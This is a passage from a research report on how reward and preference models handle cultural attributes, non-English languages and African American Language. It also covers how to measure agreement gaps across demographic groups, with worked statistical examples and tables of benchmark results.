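bits needed to describe the rule + bits needed to describe the data, given the rule.

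A complicated attribute is worth including only if the number of pairs times the average saving per pair exceeds the extra bits it adds to the rule. Suppose that recognising deference adds 500 bits. If 4% of pairs differ in deference and the more deferential answer wins 73% of those, knowing this saves an average of 0.0063 bits per pair, so the attribute is worth including after about 79,000 pairs. With a win rate of 55%, it takes about 1.7 million. Kasetty and colleagues found that real neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the order their theory predicts, but their tests did not involve preference models. More data didn't always help, because the networks sometimes learned complex but unreliable cues from it.

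*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic, and says that reliance on shortcuts can persist even with unlimited data from the same source, either because the shortcut itself predicts the winner or because it is correlated with the real cause. The two views are compatible. Enough data will give deference and politeness the right weights if the model measures deference perfectly, people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and some pairs separate the two attributes. But if the model's measure of deference is noisy, politeness will keep some of the weight that belongs to deference, however many pairs there are. Social attributes are especially likely to have this problem, since a single pronoun can change who an answer defers to.

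### Recognising an attribute and weighting it

A preference model can get an attribute wrong by failing to detect it or by giving it the wrong weight. The scores alone may not show which. If adding an appeal to faith leaves the score unchanged, the model may have missed the appeal, or training may have averaged people's opposite preferences to zero. One way to find out is to train a small classifier on the model's internal state to pick which of two texts appeals more to faith. If the classifier succeeds, the internal state contains the information, and the weight is more likely to be the problem.

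Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied something close to this distinction in *CRISP*. They wrote everyday situations in which an unstated custom determines what someone should do, and compared three kinds of answer: one that follows the custom, a generic one that leaves out the decisive action, and an equally fluent one that breaks the custom. General reward models could do well at ranking the appropriate answer above the generic one, but were considerably less reliable at ranking it above the answer that broke the custom.

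In one example, a person in Germany receives a leaving present from colleagues, and the custom is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred an answer that suggested thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. The models may have learned that the present matters but not what Germans do with it. A simpler possible explanation is that they reward specific and polite answers, which would produce the same results without detecting any custom.

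Yuan and colleagues trained their own reward model to recognise the right direction. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels by rating answers from 1 to 5, given the relevant custom. On a sample of 100 answers, its ratings agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers on another benchmark, CultureForest. Picking at random scored 56.9, and their 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.2. Seven general reward models scored between 54.5 and 56.2, which is worse than chance, though most of them beat chance on the researchers' own benchmark.

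The customs came from existing collections of cultural knowledge. A model can learn from them that opening the present is customary in Germany, but not how many Germans would prefer advice to open it or how strong their preference would be.

### New communities, dates and attributes

Training on some cultures might help a model with others, but the CultureForest result doesn't test this, because Yuan and colleagues kept only cultural groups that were in their training data. For an unseen community, a preference model has to use weights learned from the communities it was trained on. This works if the unseen community is similar to them. If it isn't, detecting the attribute well makes the errors worse, because the model applies the wrong weight more consistently.

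Time can cause the same problem. Li and colleagues' results don't show how much of PrefPalette's loss of accuracy on later comments came from changes in what people liked rather than changes in topics or voting habits.

New attributes are harder to test because most benchmarks don't label them. Ye and colleagues developed PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of the same name), a method that discourages reward models from using shortcuts. A reward model using this method scored 87.8% on the general benchmark RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a standard reward model. The questions were new to the model, but they covered chat, safety and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about how it handles honour or religious framing.

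Most remedies for scarce or misleading preference data have passed only general tests, and success on those may not carry over to cultural ones. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train language models, then tested the language models on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their scores on CARB, a cultural benchmark, explained more than 60%.

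### What the remedies add

The table shows how researchers have tested five remedies. Only the last test involved cultural attributes.

| Remedy | Tested on | What determines the preference label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten pairs that vary one attribute | Length, lists, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness | The researchers' decision that the attribute is undesirable |
| Synthesis in latent space | Helpfulness, harmlessness, summaries | The label of the original pair |
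| Reasons attached to choices | Simulated robot tasks | The choice and the reason given for it |
| Small model on sparse features | Truthfulness, safety | About 1,000 labelled examples |
| Writing criteria before judging | Cultural knowledge and values, among others | Existing preference labels and cultural reference material |

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried the first remedy on their own reward models. For example, they took pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference labels, so the model learned to score jargon lower. Across the five features, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on RewardBench. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

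The same mistake could be worse with social attributes. A developer who marks every added appeal to faith as a loss is imposing Ben's preference on Ana. Moya and colleagues use ties instead, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the shortcut. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. If m is the difference between their scores, the loss is

−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m),

which is lowest when m is zero. Ties with a large m have the most to correct, and selecting those reduced reliance on the shortcut about as much as a larger number chosen at random. But labelling a pair as a tie assumes that people don't care about the difference. That may be reasonable for padding, but for deference to elders it's the very thing a developer needs to find out. Ye and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. It penalises any correlation between scores and a list of shortcuts, so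 it could remove a group's real preference for a warm tone along with the unwanted bias.

Synthesis in latent space creates extra training data as embeddings rather than text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 pairs of answers and converted each answer into an embedding. A small neural network compressed the embeddings into a short code, added random noise and expanded the result into new embeddings. Each new embedding of a chosen answer is treated as better than each new embedding of the rejected one. Tao, Du and Li report that this method produced better reward models than synthetic text did and was 18 times as fast.

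This can make learning more stable, but it adds no new judgments. If 4% of the 1,000 pairs differ in appeals to faith, there are 40 differing pairs, and the standard error of the weight is about 2/√40 = 0.32. Ten variants of each would look like 400 pairs with a standard error of 0.1. The real uncertainty would still be 0.32, because the same 40 choices determined every label. The theoretical guarantee also helps least where preferences are faint. Tao and colleagues prove that the score difference in a synthetic pair is at least

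original score difference − error from the noise − error from the reconstruction,

leaving out constants. If people only slightly preferred the original answer, the right-hand side can be negative, and the proof no longer guarantees that the synthetic pair keeps the right order.

Another option is to train fewer parameters. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal state into features. It compared how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected answers, and kept the 128 with the largest difference in each direction. A small network then turned an answer's values on these 256 features into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples, this method matched or beat most larger reward models while training less than 1% as many parameters.

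Choosing features this way works against rare attributes. Suppose again that 40 of 1,000 pairs differ in appeals to faith, and the religious answer wins 55% of those. The feature would be active in only about four more preferred answers than rejected ones, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about six in either direction. Common but irrelevant features could easily rank above it. If the religious answer won 73% of the time, the expected difference would be about 18, so a feature that reflects a strong preference would be more likely to be selected.

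Reasons add something that the other methods lack. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, the choices alone can't show whether size or colour matters. The reason "because it picks up the large box" settles it. Their method converts the reason into a direction ψ and splits the internal representation φ of what the robot did into a part along that direction and a remainder:

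φ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ + remainder.

Training makes the first part explain the choice and limits how much the rest can contribute. When the misleading cues were changed, accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods.

An annotator's stated reason for a choice could separate politeness from deference even if the two always occurred together in the data. "I chose it because it respects her father's decision" would be much more informative than the choice alone. But people may not know or say what influenced them, and many of the annotators' explanations that Movva and colleagues checked matched none of WIMHF's active features. If an annotator wrote only "more respectful", it would be unclear whether they meant polite wording or deference.

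Writing criteria before judging also depends on information from outside the model. It raised accuracy on CARB and made the models' judgments respond more to changes in the cultural facts and less to rewording or the removal of a culture's name. However, it didn't measure how much particular people care about an attribute.

Synthetic text is much better suited to teaching a model to recognize an attribute, as PrefPalette's attribute predictors do, than to teaching it what readers prefer. An instruction to make an answer more deferential also labels the result as more deferential, but it cannot establish which version a reader will prefer. If a developer has another language model choose, the choice will reflect that model's own training, including the kind of inherited values that Christian and colleagues found.

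Synthetic text can still reduce the number of pairs people need to judge. If a language model writes every pair to differ in deference, people can make 400 useful choices by judging 400 pairs, instead of the 10,000 needed when only 4% differ. This works only if the pairs differ in little else and the judges belong to the group whose weight on deference the developer wants to learn.

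## Languages, dialects and cultures with little preference data

For most languages and cultures, developers have few preference judgments from the speakers or members themselves. English speakers supplied most of the open preference data, so reward models for speakers of other languages depend largely on translation and on what carries over from English.

### Who supplied the comparisons

The table shows the languages and judges behind five open datasets, two of which this report has not yet discussed. For one of these, *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They compared their data with the other, HelpSteer3, a multilingual dataset annotated by humans.

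| Dataset | Languages | Judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 99% English | 1,396 people, mostly White |
| HelpSteer2 | English | About 1,000 people in the United States |
| UltraFeedback | English | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Several, including about 1,100 Chinese and 200 Japanese pairs | People |
| CARE (training questions) | 1,513 Chinese, 757 Japanese, 644 Arabic | 9 native speakers |

The Community Alignment dataset has annotators in five countries, which leaves out most of the world. A full count of annotators by country isn't possible because developers seldom publish these figures. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) notes that OpenAI described InstructGPT's annotators, but most human-written preference datasets since then have come without this information.

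Text in a language may also have little to do with its speakers' culture. Guo and colleagues filtered Aya, a large collection of questions and answers by native speakers, for examples about culture. They kept 1,324 of 4,909 examples in Chinese, 600 of 3,264 in Japanese and 457 of 14,210 in Arabic.

Translating English comparisons is a cheap way to get more data, but it keeps the original raters' preferences. Suppose 70% of American raters prefer an answer that tells a student "the decision is yours" to one that tells her "the decision is your father's". If a developer translates both answers into Arabic, a reward model can learn to recognise deference in Arabic, but it still learns to weight deference as the American raters did. This hardly matters for a maths problem, which has the same solution everywhere.

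### Accuracy outside English

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 pairs from the English benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages. They removed questions with several translation errors or with ideas that don't translate. Language models prompted to act as judges were about 3 points less accurate on average in the other languages than in English. Reward models with an added scoring layer and models trained with DPO both lost more than 8 points, and the largest loss was about 13. The table shows how much accuracy varied between languages for four of the better models.

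| Model | Type | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring layer | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Scoring layer | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B | DPO | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

On M-RewardBench, the models' average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and it tended to be higher in languages with more training text. The gap is probably wider for languages with very little training text. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests models that judge answers about images, says that none of M-RewardBench's languages counts as low-resource, and adds Kazakh for that reason.

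Every language has the same questions and the same right answers, so local taste can't explain these gaps. Either the translations are faulty, the model understands the language poorly, or what it learned about good answers in English doesn't carry over. Faulty translation accounts for some of the loss, since accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower when Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system. Poor comprehension probably accounts for much of the rest. On identical questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varied by only 3 points between languages and Tülu's by 16, a difference that the translations can't easily explain.

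A more direct test would translate each pair back into English before scoring it. If accuracy recovered, the problem would be comprehension rather than the weights. Gureja and colleagues don't report this test, so their results don't measure how much of the lost accuracy comes from poor comprehension.

Their quality check shows how a translated dataset can easily lose local preferences. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the pairs and agreed with the English labels 80–87% of the time. Most disagreements concerned safety questions on which the native speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these as errors, discussed them with the annotators and refined the data, after which agreement was 94–98%. This is reasonable for a benchmark with a fixed definition of safety, but in a dataset meant to record preferences, the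 same procedure could erase a real difference in how people feel about refusals.

Newer models do much better on the benchmark. In the CARB paper, Zhang and colleagues tested models on the benchmark's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts. GPT-4o scored 80.3%, the same as its 2024 average for those languages, while the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 92.3%. *CroCo* (2026) also reports that two newer models outperform the original ones. However, *mR3* (2025) reports that English still has an advantage.

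A reward model's scores can shift between languages even when it ranks each pair of answers the same way. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines such shifts in 23 languages. (It describes M-RewardBench as professionally human-translated, but Gureja and colleagues describe it differently.) Zhang and colleagues translated the same answers into ten languages and scored them against the original prompt. One reward model was fairly consistent when the prompt was in Chinese, but two others favoured English. A developer who used either of those two to choose among answers in several languages would therefore get more English answers than the content justifies.

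People who write in English can be affected too. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found agreement gaps of 4 to 11 points, depending on the reward model, between PRISM participants with different levels of English.

### Testing knowledge of a culture

CARB has 8,576 questions in ten languages, built from material about each culture instead of translated English comparisons. Zhang and colleagues had strong language models write the answers, giving them a reference text on the relevant custom, value or idiom for the right answers and a mismatched text for the wrong ones. The questions about customs and values still came mostly from English-language sources, such as the Cultural Atlas and the World Values Survey, and GPT-4o translated them.

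Qwen3-235B, the best model overall, scored 83.4% on German culture and 69.9% on Arab culture. Its English score was 71.5%, the second lowest of the ten. Each culture has its own questions, so these differences partly reflect how hard the questions are. But across all the reward models, scores were higher and more consistent in languages with more data. Seven of the top ten models were prompted judges. Models with a scoring layer were relatively strong in English. One of them, INF-ORM, had the highest English score in the top ten, 77.5%, but scored 64.3% in Vietnamese.

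A reward model can be good at judging general answers in a language but worse at judging answers about its culture. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, INF-ORM scored 90.4% on M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark of general answers, and 70.7% on CARB, which tests cultural knowledge. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write cultural criteria scored 80.4% on M-RewardBench and 78.8% on CARB. Its training raised its M-RewardBench score by 3 points and its CARB score by 16. A developer who compared the two models only on a translated benchmark would choose INF-ORM, despite its lower score on cultural knowledge.

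Each CARB question has one right answer, so a reward model could get a perfect score on the questions about values while giving no weight to a large minority's preferences.

### A few hundred native judgments

For CARE, Guo and colleagues had native speakers rate nine language models' answers to each question for cultural appropriateness on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers then paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one and trained language models on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 150 held-out questions per culture, comparing each answer with a human reference. Its grades correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after training.

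| Language model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The largest gain, for Llama in Chinese, was 29%. All the Arabic gains came from only 644 questions. In a separate test with Chinese data, a quarter of the pairs (about 380) was enough to improve the models, especially smaller ones. So few pairs can be enough because the researchers chose pairs whose two responses differed greatly in cultural appropriateness.

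Averaged across the four models, CARE also beat a translated version of UltraFeedback, by 0.40 points in Chinese and 0.11 in Arabic. Guo and colleagues say that the general datasets had 3 to 17 times as many pairs as CARE. This is true for Arabic and Japanese, but the Chinese datasets were of similar size.

This comparison changes two things, because CARE has both questions about culture and native judges. HelpSteer3 helps separate the two, since its Chinese pairs come from human annotators but cover general topics. Training on those pairs lowered the Chinese culture scores of three of the four models. Native judgments on general questions were evidently not enough, so the choice of questions probably matters a lot.

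It's also doubtful how much of CARE's benefit comes from learning preferences rather than facts. When extra native speakers rated a sample of the answers, they agreed very closely with the original annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.84 to 0.92). This suggests that most questions had answers that people in the culture recognise as right.

Preference training did little where the model was already weak. Mistral's score on Chinese proverbs and slang fell from 2.43 to 2.20. Guo and colleagues also tested Swallow, a set of models that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text. This extra training raised Llama's Japanese score from 2.63 to 5.69, and CARE's preference pairs then raised it to 6.01. For Gemma, the extra text added 1.4 points and CARE added another 0.1. When a model is weak in a language, ordinary text can be much more useful than preference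 data.

Models trained on CARE also improved on two other cultural benchmarks in most cases, though not on the Arabic part of one of them. Transfer between cultures was less reliable. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on equal numbers of pairs about the local culture, foreign cultures, or both, using 675 pairs in Chinese and 547 in Arabic. Foreign pairs alone gave the weakest results on local questions. Adding local pairs raised the score from 4.69 to 4.87 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic, and an even mix of the two worked best. Llama had scored 3.78 and 3.30 without this training, so foreign pairs alone seem to have helped with Chinese culture but made the model slightly worse on Arab culture.

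### African American Language

Preference models can serve speakers of a dialect poorly even when there is plenty of preference data in their language. African American Language, also called African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 reward models treat African American Language.

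The researchers took 1,843 pairs from RewardBench, leaving out computer code, and applied rules to change the grammar and spelling of the prompts and answers. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The meaning should stay the same, so the better answer in each pair should still be the better one. They also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, each with one version in African American Language and one in mainstream English.

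| Test | Result for the 17 reward models |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy when prompts and answers are both in dialect | 1 to 7 points lower, 4 on average |
| Scores for rule-translated dialect answers | Lower in all 17 |
| Scores for human-written dialect texts | Lower in 6, higher in 9, no clear difference in 2 |
| Preferred reply to a prompt in dialect | Mainstream English in all 17 |

The loss of accuracy was statistically significant for 12 models, and it can affect safety as well as style. For the iPhone question, one model rated a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but rated an answer that gave the PIN as "1234" higher when the text was in dialect.

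Mire and colleagues found that the models preferred mainstream replies almost as strongly when the prompt was in dialect as when it was mainstream. The preference averaged 0.57 standard deviations for prompts in dialect and 0.62 for mainstream prompts.

The results on dialect answers are less certain. Speakers of African American Language who checked one of the translation tools rated its output only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised unnatural wording rather than the dialect itself. The human-written texts are more natural, but the researchers scored them without prompts, and tweets are not much like chatbot answers.

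It's also unclear whether a reward model should favour replies in dialect. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. To find out what these speakers prefer, researchers could collect their choices between the two. The drop in accuracy is clearly a problem, because people who ask questions in dialect still want the better answer.

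### The same answer in a different context

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. Ten reward models scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems when the problems were in standard English and when they were in African American Language. Answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher on average when the problem was in standard English, but answers to logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 higher, respectively, when it was in dialect. All the effects were small, and every model's preference depended on the type of problem. The preference could also reverse when the reward model was built on a different version of the same language model. One developer's reward model favoured standard English by 0.41 when built on a base version of Llama, but favoured dialect by 0.19 when built on a version trained to follow instructions.

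This doesn't contradict Mire and colleagues, because they changed the dialect of the answers, while Elle changed only that of the prompts. Elle's comparison is also hard to interpret, because scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. The shifts that Elle found may therefore have no effect on which answer scores highest, and they would cancel out in GRPO.

In another test, Elle used Christian and colleagues' method to score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is evidence against the simple explanation that reward models penalise certain dialect words wherever they occur. It's weak evidence of a preference for dialect, since the two lists also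 differ in formality and subject matter.

### How a dialect can lose without a vote

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, so annotators must rarely have had a choice between dialects. A reward model's scores will usually still depend somewhat on dialect, as they do on any attribute that the data barely cover.

One source is the language model on which the reward model is built. Elle measured how well nine base models predicted the standard and dialect versions of each problem, and all nine predicted the dialect version less well. On average, they gave each token in the dialect version a little over half the probability they gave tokens in the standard version. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), standard English continuations were more predictable for six models, even after a passage in dialect. But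 when the models had to choose between continuations after dialect text, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 chose dialect 63% of the time. As with inherited values, the choice of base model could affect how a reward model treats dialect.

Spelling and grammar could also lead a reward model to score dialect lower. Suppose annotators tend to reject answers with careless mistakes, so the model learns a weight of 1 on correctness. If it counts dialect features as mistakes, it might rate an answer in dialect as 0.4 points less correct than the same answer in standard English. It would then predict that only 40% of people would choose the dialect answer, even though no annotator had seen an answer in dialect.

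Elle's results make this plausible but don't prove it. Rewriting a problem in dialect changed the resulting training update about as much as randomly deleting 15% of the problem's characters, but changes of the same size could still push the model in different directions. A better test would compare a reward model's scores for natural dialect answers, standard answers, and standard answers with typos.

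Preference labels from language models can further penalize text written in dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same intent, but one was in dialect. The models rated the dialect versions more negatively, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Developers create a similar situation when they use a language model to choose between two answers, so the bias could end up in the preference data.

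Training can reduce the problem, though not reliably. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both versions the same ratings. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side. For a reward model, equal scores would also be the wrong target if speakers prefer one dialect in some settings.

### Uneven gains from tuning

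Ryan, Held and Yang studied how much of this unevenness arises when developers turn a base model into a chatbot. They used transcripts of a game in which speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English gave hints to a partner, who had to guess a secret word. Language models read each conversation up to just before the correct guess and tried to predict the word.

Before tuning, the models did about equally badly on all three varieties, at roughly 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers helped with every variety, but by different amounts. The table shows the gains in percentage points for two chatbots built on Mistral.

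| Fine-tuned model | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Over the whole process, the gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference tuning came after the fine-tuning in the table and had a much smaller effect, although one model improved significantly on American English at that stage. The study is therefore better evidence of bias from example answers than from preference data.

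Elle's tests show that a dialect gap persists in newer models, including GPT-5.5. Every model family did worse on reasoning problems in African American Language than on the same problems in standard English. In nine smaller models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 for typos or translation into another language. Elle didn't train any models, so these results support the finding that a gap exists but not the finding about which training stage widens it.

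Tuning also changed which countries' opinions the models' answers resembled. Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while its chatbot version's answers were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Similar shifts toward American opinion occurred relative to Jordan and China, but not Germany or Australia.

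Reward models can also learn to favor some countries over others. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the Starling reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it rated the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with American adults' ranking, even though GPT-4 supplied its preference labels.

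The chatbot trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking, and its own ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these seldom came up during preference tuning, so the reward model's scores on them had little influence on the chatbot. If they are right, a developer who adds prompts about more countries and cultures without also collecting local judgments could make a chatbot more biased, because the reward model's untested scores on those prompts would then shape its training.

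## Measuring performance across demographic and cultural groups

A reward model's overall accuracy can't show whether it works worse for some groups, such as speakers of a dialect, so researchers have to test each group separately. The two main methods are to measure how often the model's choices match the group's (the agreement rate) and how far the opinions reflected in its scores are from the group's opinions.

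### Agreement rates and opinion distances

The agreement rate uses real choices and is easy to understand, but a low rate doesn't always come from model error. Suppose the scores of two answers usually differ by 1 point for members of one group and by 0.5 points for members of another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group's members pick the answer they like better 73% of the time, and the second group's members 62% of the time. Even a model that predicted everyone's scores exactly would have an agreement gap of 11 percentage points. Groups may also judge different pairs. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a group that asked more divisive questions could have a lower agreement rate with the same model.

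A good agreement rate can also hide poor performance on a sparse attribute. If 4% of a group's pairs differ in appeals to faith, and the model is right on 40% of those and 66% of the rest, its overall rate is 65%. Raising its accuracy on the faith pairs to 66% would raise the overall rate by only 1 point.

Opinion distances compare a model with a group's answers to survey questions. The reward model scores each option as an answer to the question, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. If the K options have a natural order, a common measure of similarity is

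similarity = 1 − (|P_1 − Q_1| + … + |P_(K−1) − Q_(K−1)|) / (K − 1),

where P_k is the model's total share for the first k options and Q_k is the group's. The sum is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much support would have to move between options, and how far, to make the two distributions equal.

An average rating can miss differences between groups that this measure detects. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, but their similarity on this measure is only 0.75.

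With four people per group, that difference could easily be chance. Small samples also tend to make groups look further from the model than they are. Suppose a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and the model's shares match that split exactly. The model's average similarity to the answers of 100 random members is 0.96, but it falls to 0.81 with four random members and 0.50 with one.

Opinion distances also don't measure whether a model can predict individual answers. If Ana and Ben give opposite answers, a model that scores both answers equally matches their distribution perfectly, but it can't predict what either will choose. The distances also depend on the scale of the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 become shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 5 and 0 become 99% and 1%, even though the ranking is the same. Finally, people don't necessarily want a chatbot to express the opinions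 they hold.

### Nine reward models on PRISM

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* measures agreement rates on PRISM for nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It groups participants by nine characteristics and reports the gap between the highest and lowest group rates for each characteristic. The table shows the range of this gap across the nine models. The last column is a rough estimate of the gap that would appear by chance if a model served every group equally well.

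| Characteristic | Groups | People in smallest group | Largest gap (points) | Average over models | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 7–11 |
| Level of English | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 3–5 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 2–3 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 4–6 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 5–7 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 1–2 |
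| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 2–3 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 2–3 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 1–2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that religion, ethnicity and location matter most, and suggest that the uneven global distribution of annotators may be the reason. Religion has the largest gaps, but it also has ten groups, some of them tiny, and both the number of groups and the small size of some make a large gap more likely by chance.

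To see how much this matters, suppose a model has a true agreement rate of 65% for each of ten groups, and each group supplies 100 independent comparisons. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The highest of ten such rates exceeds the lowest by about 3.1 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is about 15 points even though the model is perfectly fair. With three groups of the same size, the expected gap would be about 8 points.

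Among the PRISM participants who held conversations, 711 were non-religious and 458 Christian, but only 29 were Muslim, 10 Buddhist, 6 followers of folk religions, 5 Hindu and 3 Sikh. The last column of the table uses the actual group sizes and a true rate of 65% for everyone. The higher figure comes from counting each exchange (a message and the answers to it) as one comparison, and the lower from counting every pair of answers, about 2.3 per exchange, as if they were all independent. Neither figure allows for differences between individuals within a group, which would raise both.

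On this estimate, chance could account for much of the religion gap and all of the education gap. The location gap is half as large as the religion gap, but it is about twice what chance would produce. Li and colleagues' significance tests show a similar pattern, with the strongest evidence of a difference for location in eight of the nine models and a significant difference for education in only two.

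### A large gap that wasn't significant

The model RISE-Judge had a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.217. If its agreement rate were the same for every religion, differences at least as strong as those observed would occur about 22% of the time. The model FsfairX had almost the same gap, 10.0 points, but a p-value of about 0.00000005.

The two results are compatible because the largest gap depends only on the two most extreme groups, while the significance test (Pearson's chi-squared) combines the differences for all groups and gives more weight to those with more data. The three Sikhs supplied 52 exchanges, so their rate has a standard error of at least 6.6 points if each exchange counts once. With ten groups, the test statistic has to reach 17 to be significant. If the model's rate for Sikhs were 10 points below everyone else's, this would add only about 2 to the statistic,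 while a difference of 3 points between Christians and non-religious people would add about 21.

RISE-Judge's gap therefore probably comes from one or more tiny groups, while its rates for the large groups are similar. FsfairX probably treats some of the large groups differently, but its very small p-value doesn't establish that the two groups at the extremes really differ by 10 points.

The p-values are probably too small as well. The test treats all pairs as independent, but a participant who rates four answers produces six related pairs, and the same person's choices in different conversations are also related.

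### Intervals, pooled estimates and minimum group sizes

A better analysis would treat people, rather than pairs, as the units. If a group has m members who each make n independent comparisons, the standard error of its agreement rate is

√((variance between people + p × (1 − p) / n) / m),

where p is the group's true rate. Suppose that individual rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, p is 65% and each person makes 20 comparisons. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points then takes about 7 people, 5 points takes 28, and 3 points takes 76. PRISM's 29 Muslims would just reach the 5-point level. Detecting a true 5-point difference from a very large group 80% of the time would take about 56 people.

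About 30 people is a reasonable minimum for reporting a group's rate, but too few to detect small differences. Researchers should still report results for smaller groups, with uncertainty intervals, because leaving them out could hide the people a model serves worst. Merging Sikhs and Hindus, for example, would narrow the interval but would no longer show how well the model serves either group.

A pooled estimate moves uncertain results towards the overall average:

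pooled rate = overall rate + B × (group's rate − overall rate), where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here SE is the standard error of the group's rate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Suppose the overall rate is 65%, τ is 3 points and the measured rate for Sikhs is 55%, with a standard error of 8 points. B is then about 0.12, and the pooled rate is 63.8%. If Christians also had a measured rate of 55%, their pooled rate would be about 55.4%, because their standard error is much smaller. The pooled rate for Sikhs mostly reflects the assumption that they resemble everyone else, so it isn't evidence that the model serves them well. Its interval still runs from about 58% to 69%.

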